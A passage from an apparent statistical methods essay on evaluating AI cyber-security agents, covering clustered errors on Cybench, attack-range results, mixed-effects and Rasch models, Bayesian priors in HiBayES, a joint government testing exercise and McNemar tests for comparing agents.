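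The paper gives two conflicting formulas for the uncertainty of a mean score. The first, √(μ(1 − μ)/(nT)), treats every run as independent, while the later one, the decomposition derived above, does not. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, with 26 questions and 64 runs each, the first formula gives a margin of about 2.4 points on either side of 44.2%. Mustahsan and colleagues published an interval of 28.1% to 60.4%, a margin of about 16 points, which agrees with the later formula. Even after 1,664 runs, the score is a very uncertain estimate of generalized accuracy because it rests on only 26 questions.

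Their ICC estimates also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, but their calculation is enough to explain it. They use the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance, but it also includes run-to-run noise of σ_w²/T. With few runs, this makes an agent look more consistent than it is. A tester with only three or five runs per task should subtract the estimated noise from that variance before calculating the ICC.

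The ICC is useful for judging how much extra runs will help, but it can't show whether one agent is really better than another. Mustahsan and colleagues go too far when they call an ICC of 0.75 or more good reliability and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time is very reliable, but its ICC is zero because it does equally well on all of them. And with one run per task, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(μ(1 − μ)/n) whatever the ICC is.

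ICC can also refer to a different quantity. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), it is the share of variance that comes from differences between agent configurations, so a high value means that a single run separates the configurations well. According to the paper, pooling several tasks inflates this ICC because it counts differences between the tasks' average scores as differences between configurations. Anyone who reports an ICC should therefore state which groups it compares.

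### Tasks that come in groups

Repeated runs of one task form a cluster, a group of results that tend to succeed or fail together. Related tasks can form clusters too. Challenges from one competition may share authors, software and favorite tricks, so an agent that does well on some of them is likely to do well on the rest. The calculations so far assumed that each task was a separate random draw, but 17 tasks from one competition probably give less information about hacking in general than 17 tasks from 17 competitions.

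Economists and other social scientists have long dealt with the same problem in data on pupils from one school or workers from one firm. Their usual solution is the clustered standard error, which Miller adapts to language model tests. If s_ic is the score on task i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean, the formula can be written as:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

The tester subtracts the overall mean from every score and adds up the differences within each cluster. These differences mostly cancel out when the tasks in a cluster are unrelated, but add up to a large positive or negative total when their scores rise and fall together. The tester then squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of tasks.

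The correction for related questions can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software package that accounts for clusters by resampling them whole. The paper attributes the threefold increase to asking the same question repeatedly, but Miller's figure is for different questions about the same passage.

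A simpler way to calculate how clustering could affect a small security benchmark is to use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give it as 1 + (M − 1)ρ for clusters of equal size M, where ρ is the correlation between two results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Ten runs per task with a correlation of 0.64 have a design effect of 6.76, so 400 runs give as much information as about 59 independent runs, which matches the earlier figure.

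When clusters differ in size, M becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total. Cybench has 17, 12, 9 and 2 tasks from its four competitions, which gives (289 + 144 + 81 + 4)/40 = 12.95. The design effect is therefore 1 + 11.95ρ. For an agent with a score of 50% and the same overall variances as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Correlation within a competition | Effective number of tasks | Standard error, one run per task | Standard error, ten runs per task |
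|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7.9 points | 6.5 points |
| 0.05 | 25 | 10.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 0.1 | 18 | 11.7 points | 10.8 points |
| 0.2 | 12 | 14.6 points | 13.8 points |

A correlation of 0.05 between related tasks would be hard to notice in the results, but it reduces Cybench's 40 tasks to the equivalent of 25 independent ones. At 0.1, the equivalent is 18, and the 95% margin of error with one run per task grows from 15.5 points to 23. Repeated runs do little to make up for this, because at 0.1 the standard error with ten runs per task is still larger than it would be with one run per task if the tasks were independent.

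The correlations in the table are assumptions, and the right value may differ between agents. As with tasks, a tester can skip the correction by treating the four competitions as fixed, but the score then applies only to challenges from those competitions.

### Why four clusters are too few

It might seem that testers could avoid guessing the correlation by using Miller's formula, which works from the scores themselves. With thousands of questions in hundreds of clusters, that is sensible. With four competitions, the formula can go badly wrong. Consider two imaginary agents that each solve 20 of Cybench's 40 tasks:

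| | HackTheBox (17) | SekaiCTF (12) | GlacierCTF (9) | HKCert (2) | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 points |
| Agent B | 12 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 11.0 points |

Agent A solved about half the tasks in every competition, so the differences from its mean add up to nearly zero within each cluster. The formula therefore gives a standard error of 1.8 points, less than a quarter of the ordinary 7.9. Such an even result can easily happen by chance, and it doesn't make these 40 tasks more informative than 40 independent ones. If all the tasks belonged to one cluster, the differences would add up to exactly zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero.

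Miller's formula compares each competition with an overall mean that includes that competition's own scores, which makes the differences too small on average. The estimate also relies on only four totals, so it varies a lot by chance. If four competitions had the same number of tasks and their average scores followed a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 of Miller's standard errors on either side of the score would contain the true rate only about 81% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Coverage would probably be even lower for Cybench, because almost half of its tasks come from one competition.

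MacKinnon and colleagues describe several methods that are usually more reliable with few clusters. One is the cluster jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the result changes. Simulations suggest that it typically gives the most trustworthy tests of the three standard formulas the paper compares. But it can't make up for having only four competitions. For Agent A, it gives a standard error of 2.3 points, which is still far too small to believe.

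They also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial data sets by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' deviations from the model. Randomization inference can work in some cases where the bootstrap fails. But with only four competitions, a test that randomly flips the sign of each difference has just 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. If one agent beats another in all four, two of those patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 12.5%, however large the differences are. Getting below 5% would take at least six competitions.

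Another option is to treat the four competition averages as the whole sample and use Student's t distribution, which allows for how poorly four values estimate the spread. The multiplier is then 3.18 instead of 1.96. Over many tests, the intervals have approximately correct coverage if the competitions count equally, but they are often too wide to be useful. With a correlation of 0.1 and ten tasks per competition, a typical margin would be around 35 points.

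For a benchmark like Cybench, it is probably most practical to show the result under several assumed correlations, as in the design-effect table, and explain which seem plausible. Testers could also estimate the correlation from a larger collection of challenges if they have one. They shouldn't report a clustered standard error smaller than the ordinary one just because results from four competitions happened to be similar. Including tasks from new competitions would help more than any of these corrections, and it would help even if the total stayed at 40 tasks.

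### One attack range is one task

Multi-step attack ranges, the simulated networks described earlier, are an extreme case of clustering. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the sizes of several security benchmarks and lists AISI's "The Last Ones" at 32. According to a note, this is the number of steps in its attack, while the other sizes are numbers of separate benchmark instances. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same range as a single long task with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which is the right description for statistical purposes.

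The steps depend on one another because an agent usually has to complete one before it can attempt the next. If it can't steal a password on the first machine, it can't try the attacks that need it. Results from Claude Mythos Preview show how strong this dependence is. In AISI's first test, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them. If the steps had been independent, each with a 22 in 32 chance of success, the chance of completing all 32 in one attempt would have been about one in 160,000.

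Treating the ten attempts as 320 independent steps gives a standard error of 0.8 steps for the average of 22, which is too small. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. That difference alone implies a standard error of at least 2.2 steps, before counting any variation among the seven. The analysis should therefore treat each attempt as one observation, with the number of steps as its score.

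Even the larger standard error covers only repeated attempts on this one network. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%. More attempts would narrow that interval but would not show how much success rates vary between networks, because estimating between-task variance requires at least two tasks. The same model finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, but two ranges still give only a very poor estimate of that variance. AISI excludes both from its calculation of how long a task agents can complete, saying it has too few ranges.

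Charts of range results need careful reading for the same reason. AISI shades the area between the best and worst attempts at "The Last Ones", and Liu and colleagues do the same for three runs of their benchmark. This band shows only the spread of the attempts that were run. It tends to widen as testers add attempts, while a confidence interval narrows, so the band doesn't show how precisely they know the average.

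Liu and colleagues' benchmark has a listed size of 266, made up of 110 vulnerabilities and 156 machines inside simulated networks. But the vulnerabilities come from 15 web applications and the machines from eight networks, so the benchmark has only 23 separate environments. An agent that can't get past the entrance to a network will miss most of the machines behind it. Counts of machines or steps are still worth publishing because they show where an agent gets stuck, but an error bar for performance on new targets should be based on the number of environments.

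## How does a mixed-effects model treat tasks as a random sample?

The formulas so far give an error bar for one agent's average score. A mixed-effects model is a regression that handles many agents, tasks and test settings at once by estimating each agent's chance of solving each task. It combines fixed effects, the quantities the tester wants to know (such as the difference between two agents), with random effects for the units the tester treats as a sample (such as tasks).

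Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the regression adds up its effects on the log-odds scale. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of those odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to 73%, 88% and 95%. Negative values mirror these, so −1 corresponds to 27%. For agent a and task i, the model is:

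logit(p_ai) = μ + α_a + βx_i + u_i + v_ai

| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Overall level: the log-odds for an average agent on an average task | Fixed |
| α_a | How much better or worse agent a is than average | Fixed |
| βx_i | The effect of a known feature of the task, such as human solve time | Fixed |
| u_i | How much easier or harder task i is than its known features predict | Random |
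| v_ai | How much better or worse agent a does on task i than the other terms predict | Random |

Each run of the task then succeeds with probability p_ai. The fixed terms are unknown constants. The tester assumes that the random terms come from normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_u for every u_i and σ_v for every v_ai. The regression estimates σ_u and σ_v from the data. If σ_u is 1.5 and an agent solves a typical task half the time, it solves a task one standard deviation easier 82% of the time and a task one standard deviation harder 18% of the time.

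The feature x_i is often the logarithm of the time a human expert needs to solve the task. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, fitted a success curve of this kind to each of several language models, using 552 tasks from five benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the human solve time at which its curve crosses 50%, and it was about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Only Cybench's human times came from competition records, and Peters estimated most of the others with help from an AI assistant. The curves had McFadden pseudo-R² values of 0.25 to 0.40. This statistic measures how much better a curve fits than a flat line that ignores solve time, so the times were informative but left a lot unexplained. Each model attempted each task only once, so we can't separate the remainder into luck and v_ai, the model's particular strength or weakness on that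 task.

### Partial pooling

Suppose an agent attempts five invented tasks four times each and succeeds in 12 of the 20 runs. A tester could estimate its chance on each task from that task's runs alone (no pooling), or use the overall rate of 60% for every task (complete pooling). A random effect for tasks leads to a compromise:

| Task | Successes in four runs | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
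|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| B | 4 | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| C | 3 | 75% | 60% | 73% |
| D | 1 | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| E | 0 | 0% | 60% | 7% |

Each partly pooled estimate equals the overall mean plus a fraction w of the task's distance from it:

w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/T)

Here σ_b² and σ_w² are the between-task and within-task variances from the previous section, and T is the number of runs per task. In this example the variances are about 0.181 and 0.100, so w = 0.181/(0.181 + 0.025) = 0.88. The tasks clearly differ, so each task's own result gets most of the weight. If the agent had instead succeeded 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times, chance could explain most of the differences. Then w would be 0.28, and the estimates would range only from 50% to 71%.

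This formula is exact for the beta-binomial model, in which each task's success probability comes from a beta distribution. The logistic model does much the same on the log-odds scale. Statisticians call the movement toward the mean shrinkage. It makes the estimates for individual tasks more accurate on average, because an agent that succeeds in all four runs of a task probably wouldn't succeed every time. But the average of the five estimates is still 60%, and its standard error as an estimate of generalized accuracy is still 20 points, because the agent has attempted only five tasks.

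In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five runs per task to predict how models would do over 60 attempts. If a model solved a task in all five runs, its raw success rate of 100% would imply that it would never fail in 60 attempts. On one set of 30 competition mathematics tasks, pooling cut the average error of such predictions from 12.9 points to 4.8. Yet with 30 tasks and five runs each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide, which Tironi and colleagues attribute to the small set of tasks. For all 20 models they tested this way, the intervals contained the result from 80 runs. However, those runs used the same 30 tasks, so this check doesn't test whether the intervals are wide enough for new tasks.

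### The Rasch model and the missing interaction

Test theorists have used a simpler version of this regression since the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960. The Rasch model gives each person an ability θ and each test question a difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In the Rasch model, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. In the notation above, the ability θ_a is μ + α_a, the difficulty b_i is −(βx_i + u_i), and there is no v_ai term. The difficulties can be separate fixed numbers or random draws, and with random draws the Rasch model is a mixed-effects model. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same idea to coding benchmarks, with agents as the test-takers and tasks as the questions.

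Calling b "difficulty" can mislead, because b may also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strictly it is graded and how familiar it is (*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, 2026). A task whose solution is in every model's training data would therefore look easy, even if someone who had never seen it would need advanced skill to solve it.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to one of the largest recent sets of security results. The benchmark has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair weaknesses in real software without being told what or where they are. Eleven agents each attempted every task four times, for a total of 11,000 runs. Because all agents attempted the same tasks equally often, ranking them by estimated ability gives the same order as ranking them by average score. The model also places agents and tasks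 on a common scale. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rate was 77% for the four strongest agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

The estimated difficulty of 66 tasks was above the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, so its predicted chance of solving each one was below 50%. Refitting the model to 300 resampled datasets gave a 95% interval of 48 to 78 such tasks, or 19% to 31% of the benchmark. Even with 11,000 runs, the number of tasks this hard for the best agent remains quite uncertain.

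The Rasch model also assumes that one agent's advantage over another, in log-odds, is the same on every task. The CWE-bench results contradict this. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 that Opus never did. Some of these differences must be luck, since each agent had only four attempts at each task. But if both agents had been equally likely to solve each task, and the tasks had varied in difficulty as much as the results suggest, luck would have produced only about ten such tasks for each agent.

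Leaving out the interaction can distort the estimates for individual tasks. Suppose that Opus solved a task in all four attempts and no other agent solved it. From these 4 successes in 44 attempts, the Rasch model would estimate that the task is very hard and that Opus has only about a 16% chance of solving it. Four straight successes would then be very unlikely under the model.

Omitting v_ai also makes comparisons between agents look too certain. Suppose two agents each have a 90% chance of success on half of 40 tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. They have the same strengths on 32 tasks, but only the first agent does well on four of the others, and only the second does well on the last four. With ten runs per task, a regression without v_ai would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between their scores. The standard error for similar tasks in general is 6.0 points,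 because another draw of tasks could easily include more of one agent's strengths. An observed gap of 8 points would look highly significant in the regression without v_ai, but it is only 1.3 times the correct standard error. More runs would make the problem worse, because the standard error without v_ai would shrink toward zero while the correct one could never fall below 5.7 points.

Many analyses use only the simpler model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) studies how settings such as web search affect models' answers. Its regressions include a random effect for each prompt, which allows some prompts to be harder than others. The paper describes no random effect that would let search help on some prompts and hurt on others, so repeated runs of the same prompts could make the average effect of search look more certain than it is for new prompts. By contrast, *Agent Evaluation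 Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model with several interactions to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 1,117 tasks. A single test of a few agents on 40 tasks has too little data to estimate nearly as many terms.

### NIST's narrower intervals

Keller and colleagues, whose NIST publication distinguishes the two kinds of accuracy, also tested mixed-effects models on simulated data and on 22 language models' results from three question-answering benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

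NIST compared three ways to estimate generalized accuracy. The simple average, with its ordinary standard error, gave the widest intervals. Averaging several runs per question gave narrower intervals, and the mixed-effects model gave the narrowest, while the accuracy estimates were similar. NIST says that the model's advantages hold when it is well specified, and that it requires more assumptions than simple averaging.

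A logistic mixed model usually assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, that task difficulties follow a bell curve, and that runs are independent given the agent and the task. If the regression has no interaction between agent and task, it also assumes that each task's difficulty is the same for every agent. Part of the extra precision probably comes from assuming a bell curve, because the shape of the distribution then doesn't have to be estimated from the data. Testing 22 models on the same questions also helps to estimate how much the questions vary, but it doesn't show whether this set is easier than the population it came from, because an easier set raises all 22 scores together.

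The assumptions are easier to check with hundreds of questions than with 40 tasks. With 40, a histogram of difficulties can look roughly normal even when the population has one cluster of easy tasks and another of nearly impossible ones. For a small security benchmark, reporting the simple interval next to the model's interval is safer. If the model's interval is much narrower, the tester should explain which assumption makes it narrower.

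Mixed models can also show how difficulty varies within a benchmark. NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA-Diamond question and found that chemistry questions were harder for the tested models than physics or biology questions. The estimates correlated only weakly with the question writers' own difficulty labels. Human ratings, and perhaps human solve times, may therefore be worse predictors of task difficulty for agents than testers expect.

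### How much does the prior contribute in HiBayES?

HiBayES is a framework and software package from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for fitting Bayesian versions of these models. According to the institute's summary, reliable evaluation with smaller datasets could reduce data needs and costs. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) write in *HiBayES* that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

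None of their three examples tests this. One uses 8,025 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to coding and reasoning questions. Another compares two models on benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. The third, which they describe as low in data because it has ten runs per question, has 11,650 results from GAIA, the tool-use benchmark discussed earlier.

With that much data, the Bayesian model makes little difference to the intervals. Luettgau and colleagues report 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, and the textbook formula gives almost exactly the same ranges. They argue that conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data.

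With little data, the prior matters much more, and it can contribute as much as the results in a set of fewer than 20 tasks that the agent nearly always solves. On the log-odds scale, each task adds p(1 − p) units of information, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which HiBayES uses for the overall level, adds one unit, so it counts as much as 4 tasks at a success rate of 50%, 11 tasks at 90%, and 21 tasks at 95%.

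The priors on the spreads are even stronger. For the standard deviation between domains such as coding and reasoning, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, which gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation is below 0.2 log-odds. If it is 0.1, the model pulls each domain toward the common mean as strongly as data from 400 tasks with a 50% success rate would. Their own results don't fit this prior, since 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning are 1.8 apart in log-odds. They had thousands of answers, which were enough to outweigh the prior, but a few dozen results would not be.

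Suppose an agent solves 2 of 10 cryptography tasks and 8 of 10 web tasks. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.02, so the difference is probably real. Under the priors in the first HiBayES example, however, the estimated success rates would be about 49% and 51%. Changing the scale of the half-normal prior from 0.1 to 1 would give roughly 30% and 70%. One more success or failure would change either pair of estimates only a little, but which pair the tester gets depends mainly on the prior's scale, which the tester picked before seeing any results.

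Luettgau and colleagues answer the general worry about priors by noting that testers state them openly, so others can criticize them. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which is good advice. A prior based on earlier tests of similar agents could make a small evaluation much more informative, but the conclusion would then rest on the earlier tests as well as the new ones. For any set of fewer than about 20 tasks, testers should show how the answer changes under at least two reasonable priors.

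Luettgau and colleagues also recommend calling two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe for small task sets. Two agents that each solve 5 of 10 tasks have the same Wilson interval, 24% to 76%, so this rule would call them equivalent even though one could easily be much better than the other.

In the GAIA example, most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%, and a beta-binomial model fitted the agents' results better than an ordinary binomial one. Both include a difficulty for each task, but the beta-binomial also gives every combination of AI model, task and reasoning setting its own success rate. Its better fit is evidence that AI models differ in which tasks they can solve, which is what v_ai represents.

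### The joint exercise on Cybench and InterCode

AISI and its partners applied HiBayES to security agents in a joint test by members of an international network of government AI institutes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labeled E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in InterCode-CTF. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyze the results.

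The standard setup had ten runs per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Bash commands and Python scripts. One complete pass was 1,190 runs for each model. The teams then changed one thing at a time. They tried four other temperatures, doubled the token limit, rewrote the prompt in two ways, and removed either the Bash tools or the Python tool.

The best-fitting statistical model was a hierarchical beta-binomial model that grouped tasks by benchmark and included effects for the AI model, token count, tools, prompt and temperature. The only interaction among these settings was between AI model and temperature. The fixed effects had normal priors with a standard deviation of 1, tightened to 0.5 for the interaction. Adding a level for the type of hacking made the fit slightly worse.

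The choice of benchmark mattered most, because both models did much worse on Cybench. Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their intervals overlapped slightly. Neither prompt had a significant effect, nor did removing tools. Higher temperatures clearly hurt Model E but not Model F. Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. (The list of key findings at the end of the report mistakenly swaps the two models.) Doubling the token limit led to almost no extra solved tasks.

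Seah and colleagues report that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five runs but changed little between five and ten. That fits the earlier formula for generalized accuracy. Extra runs keep improving fixed-set accuracy, however, so stopping at five would be a mistake for a tester comparing two prompts on these particular tasks. Both models were also inconsistent on InterCode. Model E had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 tasks, and Model F did on 45.

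### What could the joint exercise have missed?

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their test had limited statistical power. Their published averages allow a rough estimate of how limited it was. The InterCode results for the prompts, which the teams tested at a temperature of 1.0, were:

| Prompt | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Extra reasoning instructions | 62.0% | 55.6% |
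| Step-by-step reasoning with one example | 62.8% | 50.8% |

With the extra reasoning instructions, Model E's score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across passes. If scores under the standard prompt varied about as much, the standard error of the difference between two ten-pass averages is 4.5 × √(2/10), or 2.0 points. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, or 5.6 points. Model E's observed drop of 5.5 points is therefore about the smallest that this comparison could reliably detect.

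That minimum applies to the same 79 tasks. A prompt may help on some tasks and hurt on others, which adds uncertainty about new tasks. If the prompt's effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the minimum detectable effect for tasks in general would be about 8.5 points.

The drop for Model E is also 2.7 standard errors, which would be significant in a simple comparison on the fixed tasks. Even allowing for chance across eight such comparisons, the new prompts probably hurt this model on InterCode. The Bayesian analysis could easily miss this because it estimated a single effect for each prompt across both models and both benchmarks. Its finding of no significant effect doesn't show that prompts make no difference.

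Low scores on Cybench make relative effects hard to detect. Model E solved 10.5% of tasks with the standard prompt, and the standard deviation between passes was as high as 3.1 points. The minimum detectable effect on these tasks is therefore 3.9 points, more than a third of the model's score. A prompt that reduced Model E's successes by a quarter would go undetected about half the time.

The result for tools has a different weakness. Removing a tool took away only the agent's direct way of calling it, while Bash and Python stayed installed on the computer. Agents without the Python tool ran Python from the command line, and agents without the Bash tools ran shell commands from Python scripts. On InterCode, working around the missing Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. The test therefore shows that these agents could often manage without one of two overlapping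 tools, but not how they would do without Python or Bash.

### Tasks that every agent solves or fails

A task that no agent ever solves has no finite difficulty estimate in an ordinary Rasch fit. Raising the estimate always makes the observed failures slightly more probable, so it grows without limit. The estimate likewise falls without limit for a task that every agent always solves. Treating difficulties as random draws from an assumed bell curve keeps the estimates finite, but how extreme they are then depends on that curve.

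CWE-bench has 20 tasks that none of the eleven agents solved. These tasks are hard for current agents, but the data don't show whether a slightly better agent would solve them or whether it would take a much better one. Because every agent failed them, they also don't help rank the agents, so a benchmark with many such tasks has fewer useful comparisons than its size suggests.

A task that nobody solves may also be broken. In the joint exercise, both agents failed one InterCode task in all ten runs because their environment couldn't reach a file on the internet, although the file opened in a web browser. Another task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A regression would count both faults as difficulty, so testers should read the transcripts of the tasks with the most extreme estimates.

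### Variances from a few groups

A random effect is useful only if the data contain enough groups to estimate its spread. If the group averages follow a normal distribution and the tester knows them exactly, the 95% intervals for the true standard deviation are as follows:

| Number of groups | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
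| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 1.3 |

Forty tasks give a reasonable estimate of how much tasks vary, but Cybench's four competitions give a very poor estimate of how much competitions vary. The previous section described the same problem for clustered standard errors, and a mixed model doesn't solve it. With so few groups, non-Bayesian software sometimes estimates a variance of exactly zero and then reports intervals as if the groups didn't differ. Bayesian software avoids an estimate of zero, but its estimate depends mostly on the prior.

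The joint exercise had only two AI models and two benchmarks, so its partly pooled effects for the AI models depend heavily on the prior for how much such models differ. The estimates can describe E and F, but they provide almost no information about the next open model.

### Odds are not percentage points

Mixed models usually report effects in log-odds or as odds ratios, which don't translate into a fixed number of percentage points. If a better scaffold raises an agent's log-odds of success by 0.5 on every task, its odds are multiplied by 1.65. Its chance of success then rises from 50% to 62% on a medium task, from 10% to 15% on a hard one, and from 95% to 97% on an easy one. The same odds ratio can therefore mean a gain of 12 points on a benchmark of medium tasks and 2 points on a benchmark of easy ones.

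An agent with log-odds of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. If σ_u is 2, its expected score over all tasks is only about 65%, because hard tasks lower its chance more than easy tasks can raise it. Converting the average log-odds directly into a percentage would overstate the score. The correct score comes from calculating the probability of success at each possible task difficulty and averaging the results.

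The intraclass correlation also changes with the scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* follows a convention in which the variance of a single logistic result is π²/3, or about 3.29. With σ_u = 1.5 and no interaction, this gives an ICC of 2.25/(2.25 + 3.29) = 0.41. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the ICC defined in the previous section would be about 0.29. A planner who used 0.41 in the earlier formulas would underestimate the benefit of repeated runs.

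### A ceiling on power

Adding agents can't make up for a small sample of tasks. Experimental psychologists face the same limit when a group of volunteers responds to a set of words or pictures. As the number of volunteers grows, power usually approaches a maximum below 100%, and that maximum can be low when there are few words or pictures.

Cybench provides an example. A researcher might ask whether agents are generally worse at cryptography than at web security, for which it has 16 and 8 tasks. Suppose the true gap is 25 percentage points, tasks within each category vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each agent's result on a task adds independent variation of 35 points. With one run per agent on each task, the power at the 5% level is approximately:

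| Number of agents | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 20 | 43% |
| No limit | 45% |

With unlimited agents, the researcher would know exactly how hard each of the 24 tasks is for agents in general, but would still not know whether another set of cryptography and web tasks would show the same gap. Even with unlimited agents, the true gap would have to be about 38 points for the study to have 80% power.

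Guidelines from psychology set targets for both participants and stimuli. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments, for example from 40 people who each respond to 40 stimuli. That number doesn't transfer directly to pass-or-fail security tasks, and reaching it by running a few tasks many times wouldn't raise the limit that the number of tasks places on statistical power.

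## How large must a difference between two agents be to show up?

Suppose agent A solves 26 of 40 tasks and agent B solves 20, with one run per task. A tester who knows only these totals has to treat them as results from two separate samples. The usual test for a difference between two proportions then gives a p-value of about 0.17. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time, so the 15-point gap could easily be luck.

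Now suppose the tester also has the results for each task, and A solved all 20 tasks that B solved, plus six more. This is much stronger evidence that A is better, because A did better on every task where the results differed. An unusually easy set of tasks can't explain the gap, since it would have raised both scores. A test that compares the agents task by task gives a p-value of 0.03.

Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. It removes the effect of task difficulty that the agents share, so differences between tasks add much less uncertainty to the comparison than to a single score. However, it requires results for each task, so outsiders can run only the weaker unpaired test when a company publishes just total scores.

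### The exact test on 40 tasks

McNemar's test, published in 1947, is the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results. Tasks that both agents solved or both failed don't favor either agent, so the test uses only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The exact version of the test adds up the binomial probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one. If there are six such tasks and the same agent solved them all, p = 2 × (1/2)^6 = 0.031. With five, p is 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level.

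| Tasks in dispute | Least uneven significant split | Gap on 40 tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | None | |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 15 points | 0.031 |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 20 points | 0.008 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 20 points | 0.021 |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 22.5 points | 0.035 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 25 points | 0.041 |

With one run per task, no gap under 15 points on a 40-task benchmark can be statistically significant. Gaps of 15 points or more can also fall short of significance. For example, if ten tasks are solved by only one of the two agents, and one agent solves eight of them and the other solves two, the gap is 15 points but the p-value is 0.11.

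The true gap has to be larger still for the test to detect it reliably. In the best case, B never solves a task that A fails, and the exact test reaches 80% power when the true gap is about 19 points. If the agents get different results on 30% of the tasks, the gap has to be about 24 points. If each agent were tested on a separate set of 40 tasks, it would have to be about 30 points.

Two runs of the same agent can have different results on many tasks by chance alone. The agent from earlier sections solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it attempted all 40 tasks twice, its results would differ on about seven of them.

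Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact test because it is too conservative. With 35 to 60 pairs, its false alarm rate averaged 2.1%, not the intended 5%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.7% and stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they checked. On 40 tasks, a split of 5 to 0 would be significant under the mid-p test, so the smallest significant gap would be 12.5 percentage points. Ten disputed tasks would still have to split at least 9 to 1 to be significant. Mid-p seems the better choice for small security benchmarks, as long as the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

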